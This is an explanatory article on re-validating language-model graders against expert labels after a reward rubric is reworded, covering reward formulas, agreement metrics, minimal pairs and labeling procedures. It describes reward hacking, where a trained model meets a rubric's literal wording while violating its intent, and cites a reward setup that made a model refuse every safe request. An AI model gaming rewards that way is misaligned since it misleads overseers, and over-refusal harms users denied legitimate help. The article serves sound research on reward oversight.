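# Re-validating language-model graders against expert labels after a reward rubric is edited

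## How a grader turns a rubric into a reward, and what an edit changes

A language-model grader is a language model that scores another model's output against written requirements, called a rubric. Developers use graders in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes many responses, each response receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a mathematics problem, a short program can often supply the reward by checking the answer, but no such program exists for medical advice or a letter of condolence. For those tasks, developers write down what a good response must contain, and the grader decides whether a given response contains it. When developers reword a requirement, they need to re-validate the grader, which means comparing its verdicts with those of qualified people to check whether it applies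 the new wording as intended.

A *criterion* is one written requirement that a response either meets or fails. A *rubric* is the set of criteria, together with any examples and the rule for combining the verdicts. The *grader* reads the rubric and a response and returns a verdict; many papers call it a judge, a verifier or an autorater. An *expert label* is the verdict that a qualified person gives on a response under a stated version of the criterion. If the criterion's wording changes, a label given under the old wording may be wrong under the new one.

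### One edit, four responses

Suppose a model answers health questions, and a user writes that a cough has lasted four weeks. The rubric contains the criterion "advises the user to see a doctor". Reviewers notice that many passing responses don't indicate when to go, so the developers change the criterion to "advises the user to see a doctor and says how soon".

| How the response ends | Old criterion | New criterion |
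|---|---|---|
| "Book an appointment with your doctor for this week." | pass | pass |
| "A cough like this is worth showing to a doctor." | pass | fail |
| "Honey and rest usually help." | fail | fail |
| "See a doctor if it doesn't get better soon." | pass, probably | unclear |

The second response is a *must-change case* because its correct verdict differs between the two versions. The first and third are *must-hold cases*, whose correct verdict stays the same. The fourth is a *boundary case*, close enough to the line between meeting and failing the criterion that two sensible doctors might well disagree about it. Real rubrics have to cover such responses. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that hold online medical consultations, has a rubric that grades the urgency of referrals. When the patient needs in-person care, that rubric counts a distant, conditional "if it doesn't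 get better, then go" as a conflict with the correct referral.

Because the new criterion only adds a requirement, the correct verdict on a response can change from pass to fail but not from fail to pass. So if a grader fails a response under the old wording and passes it under the new, at least one verdict is wrong. The cause may just be *run-to-run noise*, a grader's tendency to change its verdict when given the same prompt again.

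### From verdicts to a reward

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for yes-or-no verdicts. Each criterion *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The grader returns *g*ₖ = 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

R = [ Σ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ) (over negative weights) ] ÷ Σ |*w*ₖ| (over all weights)

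which always lies between 0 and 1. Say the cough rubric has three criteria: the one about the doctor (weight 5), "names a likely cause" (weight 3) and "recommends antibiotics without an examination" (weight −2). Take the first two responses in the table and assume that both name a cause and neither mentions antibiotics. Under the old wording each earns (5 + 3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 1. Under the new wording the first still earns 1, and the second earns (0 + 3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

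Training depends on the difference between those two numbers. The algorithm in that paper, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If both responses score 1, training favours neither, but if the response that gives a time scores 1 and the other scores 0.5, training favours the one that gives a time. If the grader still passes "worth showing to a doctor" after the edit, both responses stay at 1 and the edit has no effect on them, even though the rubric file has changed and everyone involved believes that the model is learning to mention timing. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that correcting even one erroneous award can reverse a response's standing relative to its group.

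Some graders read the whole rubric at once and give a single overall score, as in *Judging the Judges* (2026), so there is no verdict on the edited criterion to compare with an expert's. To get one, the developers have to give the grader that criterion separately, which is a slightly different task from the one it performs in training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out another problem, which arises with graded scores. A grader may correctly score satisfied criteria above unsatisfied ones but separate them by a wider margin on one criterion than on another, so that criteria with equal weights contribute unequally. Rewording a criterion could presumably change that margin, and therefore the criterion's influence, even if the grader still correctly distinguishes the responses that satisfy it from those that don't.

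### Why developers edit the words

In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank responses and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The reward model learns only from the rankings and never receives the instructions those people followed, so changing the instructions requires collecting new rankings.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes two problems with human preference data at OpenAI. Some annotators who ranked responses about self-harm favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country. Fixing such a preference often means relabeling the data or collecting more. A worse problem appeared only after a full training run, when the model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The researchers traced this to the comparison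 data for safe requests, because only a third of the examples included a refusal with a low rating. Human safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training set, but it was enough to cause these refusals. The researchers fixed the problem by adding refusals from a hand-written list of about 50 to the data and training again.

Editing the doctor criterion takes four words, and the change, along with any mistake in it, affects every response the next time the grader runs. The grader's earlier record is limited evidence that it will apply the new wording correctly. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, argue that researchers must test a model judge against human judgments every time they use it with a new model, task or domain. A reworded criterion is a smaller change than a new task, but the developers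 measured any earlier agreement on a different question.

### Intent, text and application

After an edit, three things can differ: what the rubric's writers want to reward (the *intent*), what the criterion means to a competent reader (the *text*), and which responses the grader passes (the *application*). *Steering Semantic Data Processing With DocWrangler* (2025) draws a similar distinction for people who run language models over large document collections. Its "gulf of specification" is the gap between what users want and the prompt they write. Its "gulf of generalization" remains even when the prompt is clear, because the model may still fail to follow it on the actual data. The distinction applies to reward design with little change, although the paper is about document processing.

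A criterion's wording can fail to capture what its writers intended. The writers of the new criterion surely want the timing to fit the symptom, but the text requires only that the response give a time. A response that tells a user with crushing chest pain to see a doctor "within the next few months" meets the criterion as written, and an expert who passes it has read the criterion correctly. Training may lead a model to exploit such gaps, since adding "within two weeks" to every answer, whatever the complaint, would earn the full reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses the term "linguistic reward hacking" for responses that satisfy the literal wording of a rubric but violate its meaning. The survey presents this concept as its own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding. To test for the gap, the criterion's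 writers can ask experts who did not help write it to label responses from the text alone, then compare those labels with their own verdicts. Where the two differ, the wording needs to be revised, and changing the grader will not help.

In a gap between text and application, the experts agree that "worth showing to a doctor" gives no time, but the grader passes it anyway. This is a *false pass*. A *false fail* is a response that experts pass and the grader fails. *MetaRubric* describes one source of false passes, "vacuous credit", in which graders give high scores on a criterion although the response lacks the required information. The credit can persist after the researchers delete that information from a response that had it. The grader may also rely more on associations from its training than on the definition it is given. In political text annotation, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026),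 in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found that models rarely followed definitions that the researchers had reassigned to different labels. The test for this gap compares the grader's verdicts with expert labels, both based on the same new text.

Comparing the grader directly with the authors, without checking either against the rubric's text, shows whether the reward matches what the authors want, which is what they ultimately care about. But it cannot locate a fault, and two faults can hide each other. Suppose the grader fails the chest-pain response because "within the next few months" is terrible advice, even though the text allows it. The grader then agrees with the authors only because it departed from the text. A more literal grader would pass the response and disagree with them.

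Developers can also compare the old and new wording without human labels, by running the same grader on the same responses under each and counting the verdicts that change. Some changes are to be expected. In text annotation, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* that replacing a definition with a competing one changed more labels, on average, than paraphrasing a definition did. But developers need expert labels to tell whether the verdicts changed on the right responses.

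In a production system, a reward can differ from what its designers intended for a long time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing and unintended tendency to mention goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score responses with those words higher than responses to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread to responses outside that personality. OpenAI does not say whether a grader with a written rubric produced this reward, so the case is evidence about rewards in general.

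### From moderation policies to rewards

People were checking a model's verdicts against a small set of expert labels, and then revising the text it follows, before they used this method for rewards. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes such a loop for writing moderation policies. Policy experts label a small number of examples according to the policy, and GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. The experts then review the disagreements, ask GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the definitions and clarify the policy. GPT-4's labeling and the experts' review are repeated until the experts are satisfied with the policy. According to OpenAI, this cut the time for developing a policy from months to hours, and language models "can instantly adapt to policy updates".

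A re-validation has to test that last claim, and the loop is not well suited to doing so. It responds to a disagreement by clarifying the policy, which is the right remedy for a flaw in the text but may do little about a flaw in the grader. It also uses the same examples throughout, so after several rounds of revision the policy fits those examples, and agreement on them is no longer much evidence of agreement on others. The usual protection is a *held-out set*, labeled cases that nobody uses while writing or tuning the rubric.

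Mu and colleagues brought the same idea into training. They broke a simplified example of a safety policy into *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about a response such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental towards the user". For each proposition, a grader estimates the probability that it is true. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score of an ordinary reward model, and the researchers fit the weights so that ideal responses rank above flawed ones. Because the grader supplies probabilities, an edit to a proposition can change the reward even when the yes-or-no answer stays the same.

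To tune the grader's prompts, the researchers labeled 518 responses by hand, marking each proposition true or false. They ran the current prompt on this "Gold" set, studied the mistakes, rewrote the prompt and ran it again, often several times for one proposition. Mean accuracy on the set depended heavily on the grader, ranging from 43.8% for the smallest model, which is worse than a coin toss, to 93.6% for the largest, a model of about GPT-4's size. So good results with one grader don't show that a prompt works with another. The 93.6% is probably somewhat too high, since the researchers measured it on the same set they used to tune the prompts. Because they labeled the responses according to their own policy, the figure directly measures how well the grader's judgments match what they intended.

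In *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI reports that it has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. One advantage it cites is that developers can update the rewards quickly by changing or adding rules.

Since then graders have become better suited to frequent edits. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents open models that classify content for safety by reasoning through a written policy each time, so a developer can revise the policy without retraining them. The models follow the approach of an internal tool, which OpenAI first trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than one that reasons directly from the policy.

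Rubrics are also used beyond refusals and apologies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied them to medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Language models wrote the criteria from reference answers because rubrics written by human experts were scarce. Shan and Shao read recent technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that developers increasingly build rubric-like criteria into production training, though the reports only partly document the practice.

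Some newer systems rewrite the criteria during training. One replaces a criterion such as "Ensure mathematical accuracy" with one like "The answer is 144, derived from perimeter 48". A person can easily check the second criterion against the problem, but it is harder to say whose intent it expresses, since a model wrote it and the rubric's authors may not have read it before it was used to set rewards.

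## Choosing boundary cases and measuring agreement

A random sample of responses is a weak test of an edited criterion because most responses should get the same verdict under both versions. For example, experts might grade 200 answers to questions about lingering coughs. They pass 120 under the old criterion, "advises the user to see a doctor", and 100 of those 120 under the new one, which also requires the answer to say how soon. The verdict should change for the 20 answers that pass only the old criterion (the must-change cases) and stay the same for the other 180 (the must-hold cases).

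Suppose the grader ignores the edit and is otherwise perfect. It still passes 120 responses and fails 80.

### Measuring agreement on the 200 responses

*Raw agreement* is the share of responses on which the grader and the experts give the same verdict. Here they agree on the 100 responses that meet the new criterion and the 80 that fail both versions, so raw agreement is 180 of 200, or 90%.

*Kappa* corrects that figure for luck:

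κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their pass rates but gave out verdicts at random. The grader passes 60% of responses and the experts 50%. By chance, both would pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of the responses and both would fail 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so *p*ₑ is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

The *false-pass rate* is the share of expert-failed cases that the grader passes, here 20 of 100. The *false-fail rate* is the share of expert-passed cases that the grader fails, here 0 of 100. The share of must-change cases that the grader judges correctly is 0 of 20.

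Unlike this stale grader, a second, noisy grader applies the edit but makes 20 scattered mistakes on must-hold cases, ten in each direction.

| Measure | Stale grader | Noisy grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-pass rate | 20% | 10% |
| False-fail rate | 0% | 10% |
| Must-change cases correct | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Must-hold cases correct | 180 of 180 | 160 of 180 |

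Agreement and kappa do not distinguish these graders, although only one would teach the model the new behavior of naming a time. The false-pass rates differ, but a 20% rate could come from any kind of leniency, so only the last two rows show whether the edit worked.

### Published cut-offs for kappa

Developers often judge a kappa by a published scale. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, Google's guide to model graders for web developers, rates a kappa below 0.60 as poor, 0.61 to 0.80 as good ("Proceed with this rubric"), and anything higher as "almost too good to be true". The stale grader's kappa of 0.80 is at the top of the good band.

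The guide sets those bands for agreement between human experts, where a low kappa points to a vague rubric. For the grader, it recommends precision (the share of the grader's fails that are right) and recall (the share of the experts' fails that the grader catches). These don't expose the problem either, since the stale grader has 100% precision and 80% recall. The guide advises realigning a grader when its underlying model changes or when the application's features change fundamentally, but it does not list a reworded rubric among the reasons.

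A higher cut-off would not help much, because a grader can ignore a narrow edit and still have a high kappa. When experts pass exactly half the responses, *p*ₑ is 0.5 whatever the grader does. A grader whose only mistakes come from ignoring an edit that changes the correct verdict on *m* of *n* responses therefore has a kappa of 1 − 2*m*/*n*. For the 200 responses, that is 0.61 with 39 must-change cases and 0.96 with only 4.

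Averaging over criteria makes errors even harder to see. If the cough rubric has three criteria and the developers pool the verdicts on all of them, the same 20 errors are now among 600 verdicts, and raw agreement rises to about 97%. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three graders with a human consensus on seven safety criteria for conversations with users who show signs of psychosis. The average kappa was 0.66, in the range the paper calls "substantial", but kappa for individual grader-criterion pairs ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

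### Finding the must-change cases

Before looking for must-change cases, the rubric's editors can first check whether any exist. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for building rubrics for model judges, merges two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. The same test works for an edit. If the editors can't produce a response that passes one wording and fails the other, they have changed the phrasing but not the requirement.

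When an edit only adds a requirement, developers with trustworthy old labels can ask experts to reread just the 120 old passes. Rereading only those is not enough when an edit loosens the criterion in one respect and tightens it in another. In a pool of many thousands of responses, even the old passes may be too many to read.

A search can narrow the pool. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes one for content moderation, where a system uses a library of labeled cases to decide new ones. After a policy change, keyword search and embedding retrieval (which finds texts with similar meaning) pick out the cases the change might affect, and moderators inspect them and update the labels. For the cough criterion, developers could look for old passes that lack words such as "today", "days" or "week". The search will miss some cases, but it doesn't depend on the grader's verdicts.

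Mining shows experts only the responses whose verdicts differ between the two wordings. This takes little of the experts' time and is a good way to catch must-hold cases where the grader's verdict changed but should not have. But it cannot find must-change cases where the verdict stayed the same. The stale grader returns the same 200 verdicts under both wordings, so mining finds no cases, and the developers may conclude that the edit hardly matters.

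Even when mining finds must-change cases, the grader's score on them is misleading. Suppose they should all go from pass to fail. The grader's verdict changed on every mined case, so the new verdict is correct unless it went from fail to pass. The grader will therefore score close to 100% on these cases, however many other must-change cases it got wrong.

Mining can miss many must-change cases. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians, and used a language model to reverse the meaning of one criterion for each. A second model then graded the same response under both versions. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for responses written by one model and 32.2% for those written by another, so mining would have missed most of these cases. The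 grader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty despite a manual check, so current graders probably do better. Mining also flags responses whose verdicts changed for reasons other than the rubric edit. In a small test of pairwise judging, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a judge given identical inputs changed its verdict on 6.4% of items, which would be about 13 of the 200 responses.

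### Writing minimal pairs

The surest way to get must-change cases is to write them. Linguists have long used *minimal pairs*, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one acceptable and the other not. For an edited criterion, the pair is two responses that differ only in the feature the edit added. If the edit requires a response to name a time, for example, an expert can take a real response that names one and delete only the time. If the grader passes both versions, their length, tone or medical content can't explain the error, because those are the same.

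*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a general method. For ten language datasets, experts made small changes to test items that typically changed the correct answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the changed items than on the originals. The paper also proposed a stricter score, *contrast consistency*, which gives a model credit only if it answers every item in a group correctly. This score suits an edited criterion well because on pairs where only one item includes a time, the stale grader judges half the items correctly but never both items in a pair, so it scores zero.

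A few more variants make the test sharper:

| How the response ends | Old | New | What a wrong verdict under the new criterion suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "See your doctor about the cough this week." | pass | pass | The grader has become too strict |
| "See your doctor about the cough." | pass | fail | The grader ignores the edit |
| "See your doctor about the cough, and rest this week." | pass | fail | Any mention of time satisfies the grader |
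| "Rest this week and the cough should ease." | fail | fail | The new words have displaced the old requirement |

Evidence about how graders go wrong can suggest further variants. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* sorted 53,447 cases in which a training grader gave credit but three stronger models all refused it. In 32.9% of them, the criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. A response that recommends a doctor but gives no time fits this pattern. In another 21.1%, the response was only on the right topic, and in 17.9% the grader inferred a claim that the response never made. The mix was nearly the same for a weak grader and a strong one, though the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors. A model sorted the cases, so the percentages are approximate, but they are a reasonable guide to which near misses to write first.

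Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who know the task best write the pairs without seeing any model's output, because otherwise the cases drift toward that model's quirks. They estimate that writing about 1,000 good items takes roughly a person-week. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns that if a model checks the labels and prefers the same sentences as the tested model, the check selects items on the outcome that the test should measure. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a workable compromise in *RubricEval*, a benchmark for graders. They had GPT-4.1 make minimal edits that turned passing responses into failing ones and the reverse, and human annotators verified every edit.

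Gardner and colleagues point out that a set of written pairs can reveal a misplaced boundary but can never confirm a correct one, since no one can write every variant. The pairs also don't show how often a fault occurs in practice, because people chose what went into them. Developers need natural responses as well to measure that, and they should report the scores on pairs and on natural responses separately.

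### Cases on the line

"See a doctor soon" conveys some urgency but gives no date, so the criterion's writers have to decide whether it counts as saying *how* soon. If they decide it doesn't, the response becomes a must-change case, and they may want to add it to the rubric as an example. If they add it, they can no longer use it as a test, because the grader's instructions will contain the answer. The test set will then need other responses of the same type, such as "don't leave it too long" or "mention it at your next checkup".

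A three-way label records such cases separately. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of research reports written by AI agents, ten PhD-level annotators marked 3,695 report-criterion pairs as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Their initial kappa on the three labels was 0.84. The benchmark counts "partially satisfied" as a fail when comparing these labels with graders' verdicts. That rule would fail "soon" under the new criterion, but developers who keep the middle label can still count the verdicts that depend on the rule.

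They should also score these cases separately from the clear ones. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of graders for software engineering, finds that when people disagree with each other, comparing a grader with their pooled label often makes the grader appear to match or surpass humans. Experts have to settle their disagreement over "soon" through the labeling procedure before anyone can count the grader's verdict as an error.

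### How bad responses can hide a bad grader

All 20 must-change cases in the cough example should fail under the new criterion, so a grader that fails everything would judge them all correctly. The must-change score is therefore informative only alongside the false-fail rate, which is 100% for that grader.

The same problem affects accuracy over a whole test set. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, had a grader check reports on the security of simulated cloud systems, where a report passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. With a checklist drafted by a model, the grader passed just 5.6% of the correct reports and failed 98.6% of the flawed ones. If *b* is the share of flawed reports in the test set, then

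accuracy = 0.986*b* + 0.056(1 − *b*)

With half the reports flawed, that comes to 52%, barely better than chance. With the same grader and checklist, it rises to 80% when 80% of the reports are flawed, and to 89% when 90% are. When more than 80% of the reports were flawed, this useless checklist scored higher than a hand-written one that passed nearly all the correct reports. The researchers warn that people commonly build such test sets by planting defects, so most of the items are flawed. In their experiments, the strictness came mainly from what the checklist asked for, and changing the grading model moved the results by only a few points.

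Something similar happens without planted defects. In *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agent behavior from records of real use, human annotators passed only 16.7% of responses, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. The paper's panel of graders passed 60.7% of the responses that the humans passed, and the humans passed 44.7% of the responses that the panel passed. These figures imply that the panel agreed with the humans about 81% of the time, slightly less often than a grader that failed everything.

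Kappa does reveal this kind of fault. For the drafted checklist on a set with 90% flawed reports, it is about 0.07. But kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. When *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) compared ratings of text extracted from legal judgments, one dimension had a kappa of −0.11 although the ratings matched exactly 78.6% of the time. Almost all the ratings fell into one category, so chance agreement was close to actual agreement and tiny differences had a large effect on kappa.

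Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that doesn't depend on the mix. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two shares: the expert passes that the grader passes and the expert fails that it fails. For the drafted checklist it is 52% on any test set. The same two rates also determine how well a grader can compare models. If two models truly differ by Δ in how often they meet a criterion, the grader will on average report a difference of

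(1 − false-fail rate − false-pass rate) × Δ

For the stale grader the factor is 1 − 0 − 0.20 = 0.80, which suggests that four fifths of any improvement will show up in its scores. That holds only if the errors are spread evenly over the failing responses. If training changes "worth showing to a doctor" to "see a doctor this week", the stale grader passes both versions, so its scores show none of the improvement, even though its balanced accuracy is 90%.

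Error rates also need a stated denominator. In *ShellBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, people reviewed 278 of a grader's verdicts and agreed with 89.9% of them, for a kappa of 0.75. They confirmed 186 of its 198 passes and 64 of its 80 fails. One in five of the grader's fails was therefore wrong, but the false-fail rate as defined here is 8%, because it divides those 16 errors by the 202 cases that people passed. The false-pass rate is 16%, or 12 of the 76 cases that people failed. The sample was stratified by the grader's verdict, so the false-fail and false-pass rates may differ for the whole benchmark.

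### Benchmarks that score one criterion at a time

*RubricEval* contains 3,486 judgments, each consisting of an instruction, a response and one criterion that the response either meets or fails. To select them, Pan and colleagues had four models grade each response against its whole checklist at once, then discarded every criterion on which all four grades matched. The models graded the remaining criteria again, one at a time. If their grades now matched, the case went into the Easy set, which has 2,034 judgments. If the grades still differed, two reasoning models were given the four models' arguments and graded the case. If those two grades matched, the case went into the Hard set, which has 1,452 judgments. The researchers dropped the cases on which the two reasoning models differed.

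| Grader | Balanced accuracy, Easy | Balanced accuracy, Hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

These models are about a year old or older, so the drop from Easy to Hard is more informative than the scores themselves. The ranking is also affected by how the Hard set was built and labeled. OpenAI's o3 was one of the two models that ruled on the Hard cases, so its first place partly reflects agreement with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 55.7% on the Hard set, but it was one of the four models whose disagreements defined that set, so on every case at least one of the four had to be wrong. People checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85%.

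Selecting cases by disagreement, like mining, misses any mistake that all the graders share. On a separate set of 506 human-labeled cases, the four models' unanimous verdicts were wrong 3.4% of the time. That rate is low, but nobody knows whether it would stay low just after an edit, when several graders might keep applying the same familiar reading.

GPT-4.1 reached 82.2% when it graded each criterion separately and 70.4% when it graded the whole checklist at once. If the grader reads the full rubric during training, testing it on the edited criterion alone will probably overstate its performance.

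*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses long material to make grading difficult. Its 2,458 human-labeled judgments cover research reports of about 7,100 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) and records of coding sessions of about 49,400. The best of 18 models reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding sessions, close to the human reference scores of 94.5% and 90.5%. Before labeling, however, the researchers removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or unverifiable, and their filter excluded criteria that combine several independent conditions. It might have excluded "Advises the user to see a doctor and says how soon", for example. High scores on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well a model judges the kind of criterion that edits often produce.

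In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) drew 24 investment-banking tasks at random from a pool of 100, without selecting for difficulty. They kept all 2,464 criteria, which two bankers labeled independently with a kappa of 0.82. Responses met 66.3% of the criteria, so the researchers scored graders by F1 on the unmet ones, which combines precision and recall. F1 also depends on the share of criteria that are unmet. A grader that marks everything unmet would score 0.50 on these tasks and 0.75 on the researchers' second dataset, where most criteria are unmet. Their own grader scored between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on the model behind it. With Gemini 3 Flash, it erred on 4.8% of criteria about literal figures and 16.1% of those about visual presentation.

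All three benchmarks keep the wording of each criterion fixed, so none of them measures how a grader responds to an edit. In the closest experiment, Dücker and colleagues added general guidance on banking conventions to the grader's prompt. The grader then marked criteria unmet 2.2 percentage points more often. It caught more real failures but also raised more false alarms, and the two effects roughly cancelled out, so F1 did not measurably change.

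## Collecting expert labels and resolving disagreements

Every score in a re-validation is calculated as if the expert labels were correct, but editing a criterion makes some of them obsolete. The edit to the doctor criterion only tightens it, so only the old passes are in doubt. If an edit only loosens a criterion, the labels in doubt are the old fails. Changing the criterion to "advises the user to see a doctor or a pharmacist and says how soon" would put both passes and fails in doubt, so experts would have to reread every answer. Developers can identify which labels are in doubt only if they store each label with the version of the criterion the expert used.

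Having a model write the new labels would be cheaper, but the labels may repeat the model's own mistakes about what should pass. Asgari and colleagues tried something similar to repair the checklist that passed only 5.6% of correct security reports. A model wrote test reports with intended verdicts, a grader marked them, and the model revised the checklist wherever the verdicts differed. The verdicts matched on 71 or 72 of the 72 reports in every round, yet after three rounds the checklist still passed 5.6% of the correct reports. The model had written its "passing" reports to its own standard, which included advice on fixing the faults, so comparing the verdicts could not reveal that the standard was wrong. One revision based on 36 labeled reports raised the figure to more than 80%, and the checklist still caught every flawed report it had caught before.

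Experts' standards can shift too, even when the text stays the same. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate a research idea from 0 to 10 and then, typically about three weeks later, rate it again among new ones. The reliability of the repeated ratings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. Between the rounds, they tuned a model to the first ratings, and correcting for the drift eliminated its apparent gains in the second round. Rating an idea takes much more judgment than checking an answer for a date, so experts probably drift less on the doctor criterion. It is still worth checking for drift by including in a relabeling batch some old passages that name an explicit time, such as "this week". If experts now fail those, something other than the edit has changed.

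### Labeling from the new text alone

Each expert should work alone from the new wording and see the user's message and the response, but not the old label, the grader's verdict or colleagues' answers. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) describes a case in which two model judges classified a response as recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. A clinician who saw only the patient's message and the response thought the same hedged text put off the decision, and that the patient needed a definite, urgent recommendation. If the clinician had seen the judges' answer first, they might not have read the response that way.

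The validation in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) is a good example to follow. Three chief physicians judged every criterion for 159 responses. None of them had helped write the rubrics, and none saw the others' verdicts or the grader's. The researchers scored each physician against the verdict the other two shared, and a fourth physician ruled when those two disagreed.

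Seeing the raters' labels can also sway adjudicators. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how models revise their answers over several turns, the adjudicator first records a judgment with the raters' labels hidden. The adjudicator then sees the labels, named X and Y in random order, and records a final decision with the evidence, a reason code and a note of any ambiguity.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports a riskier design. A clinician judged blind whether patients qualified for clinical trials and disagreed with the reference verdict on 15 of 32 patient-trial pairs. The clinician then read the reasoning of the five judges behind the reference, along with further arguments supporting it, and could revise their own verdict, stand by it or mark the case as ambiguous. They stood by their own verdict once. The reference may have been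 defensible in nearly every case, or the clinician may have been swayed by reading several arguments for only one side, and the design can't distinguish between these explanations. The three options are worth keeping if the adjudicator sees the case for each side.

Some disagreements between experts don't need to be resolved. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes criteria such as "preserves the emergency instruction", where one of two disagreeing clinicians has made a mistake, from criteria such as "is complete enough", where both may have good reasons. It recommends adjudicating the mistakes and keeping the reasoned disagreements as information. It also cites an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists showed only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended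 on which urologist supplied the reference. Developers can discover this dependence only if they keep the individual labels as well as the adjudicated verdict.

### Why authors and outsiders should both label

The people who wrote a criterion are the best judges of what they meant, but because they already know, they are poor judges of whether the wording conveys it. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, give an example from political science, where researchers classify texts with a *codebook*, a set of written category definitions that serves as a rubric. Coders use one such codebook to classify politicians' statements about European summits as claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame or merely describing. Its author reported agreement of 0.78 after several rounds of training coders and refining the codebook. When other researchers gave independent coders only the released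 version, agreement was about 0.43. Both figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

The two groups differed in more than their training, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. Still, Tai and Li's explanation is plausible, because trained coders settle hard cases in discussion and don't write down every convention they agree on.

Suppose a criterion for advice to see a doctor requires that the response "says how soon", and the people who wrote it agreed in a meeting that "soon" is too vague to count. They all fail "see a doctor soon", while outside doctors, who have only the criterion's wording, split over it. A grader is in the same position as the outside doctors because it receives the text and none of the discussion, so the writers' agreement doesn't show how a grader will interpret the wording. Training the outside doctors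 until they agree would only hide the problem, because the criterion would still lack whatever the training taught them.

The pattern of labels shows what to repair. If outside labelers agree with one another but not with the rubric's authors, the rubric clearly says something its authors didn't mean. If the outside labelers disagree with one another but the authors don't, the rubric is too vague. If the authors disagree among themselves, they have to settle the question before anyone can write the answer into the rubric.

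### Agreement between experts as a limit

Experts who read the same text carefully still disagree, and this limits what a grader's score can show. The largest medical example comes from OpenAI's HealthBench, for which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases to test graders. Each case paired a response with one of 34 widely used criteria, and nearly every case received verdicts from exactly two physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

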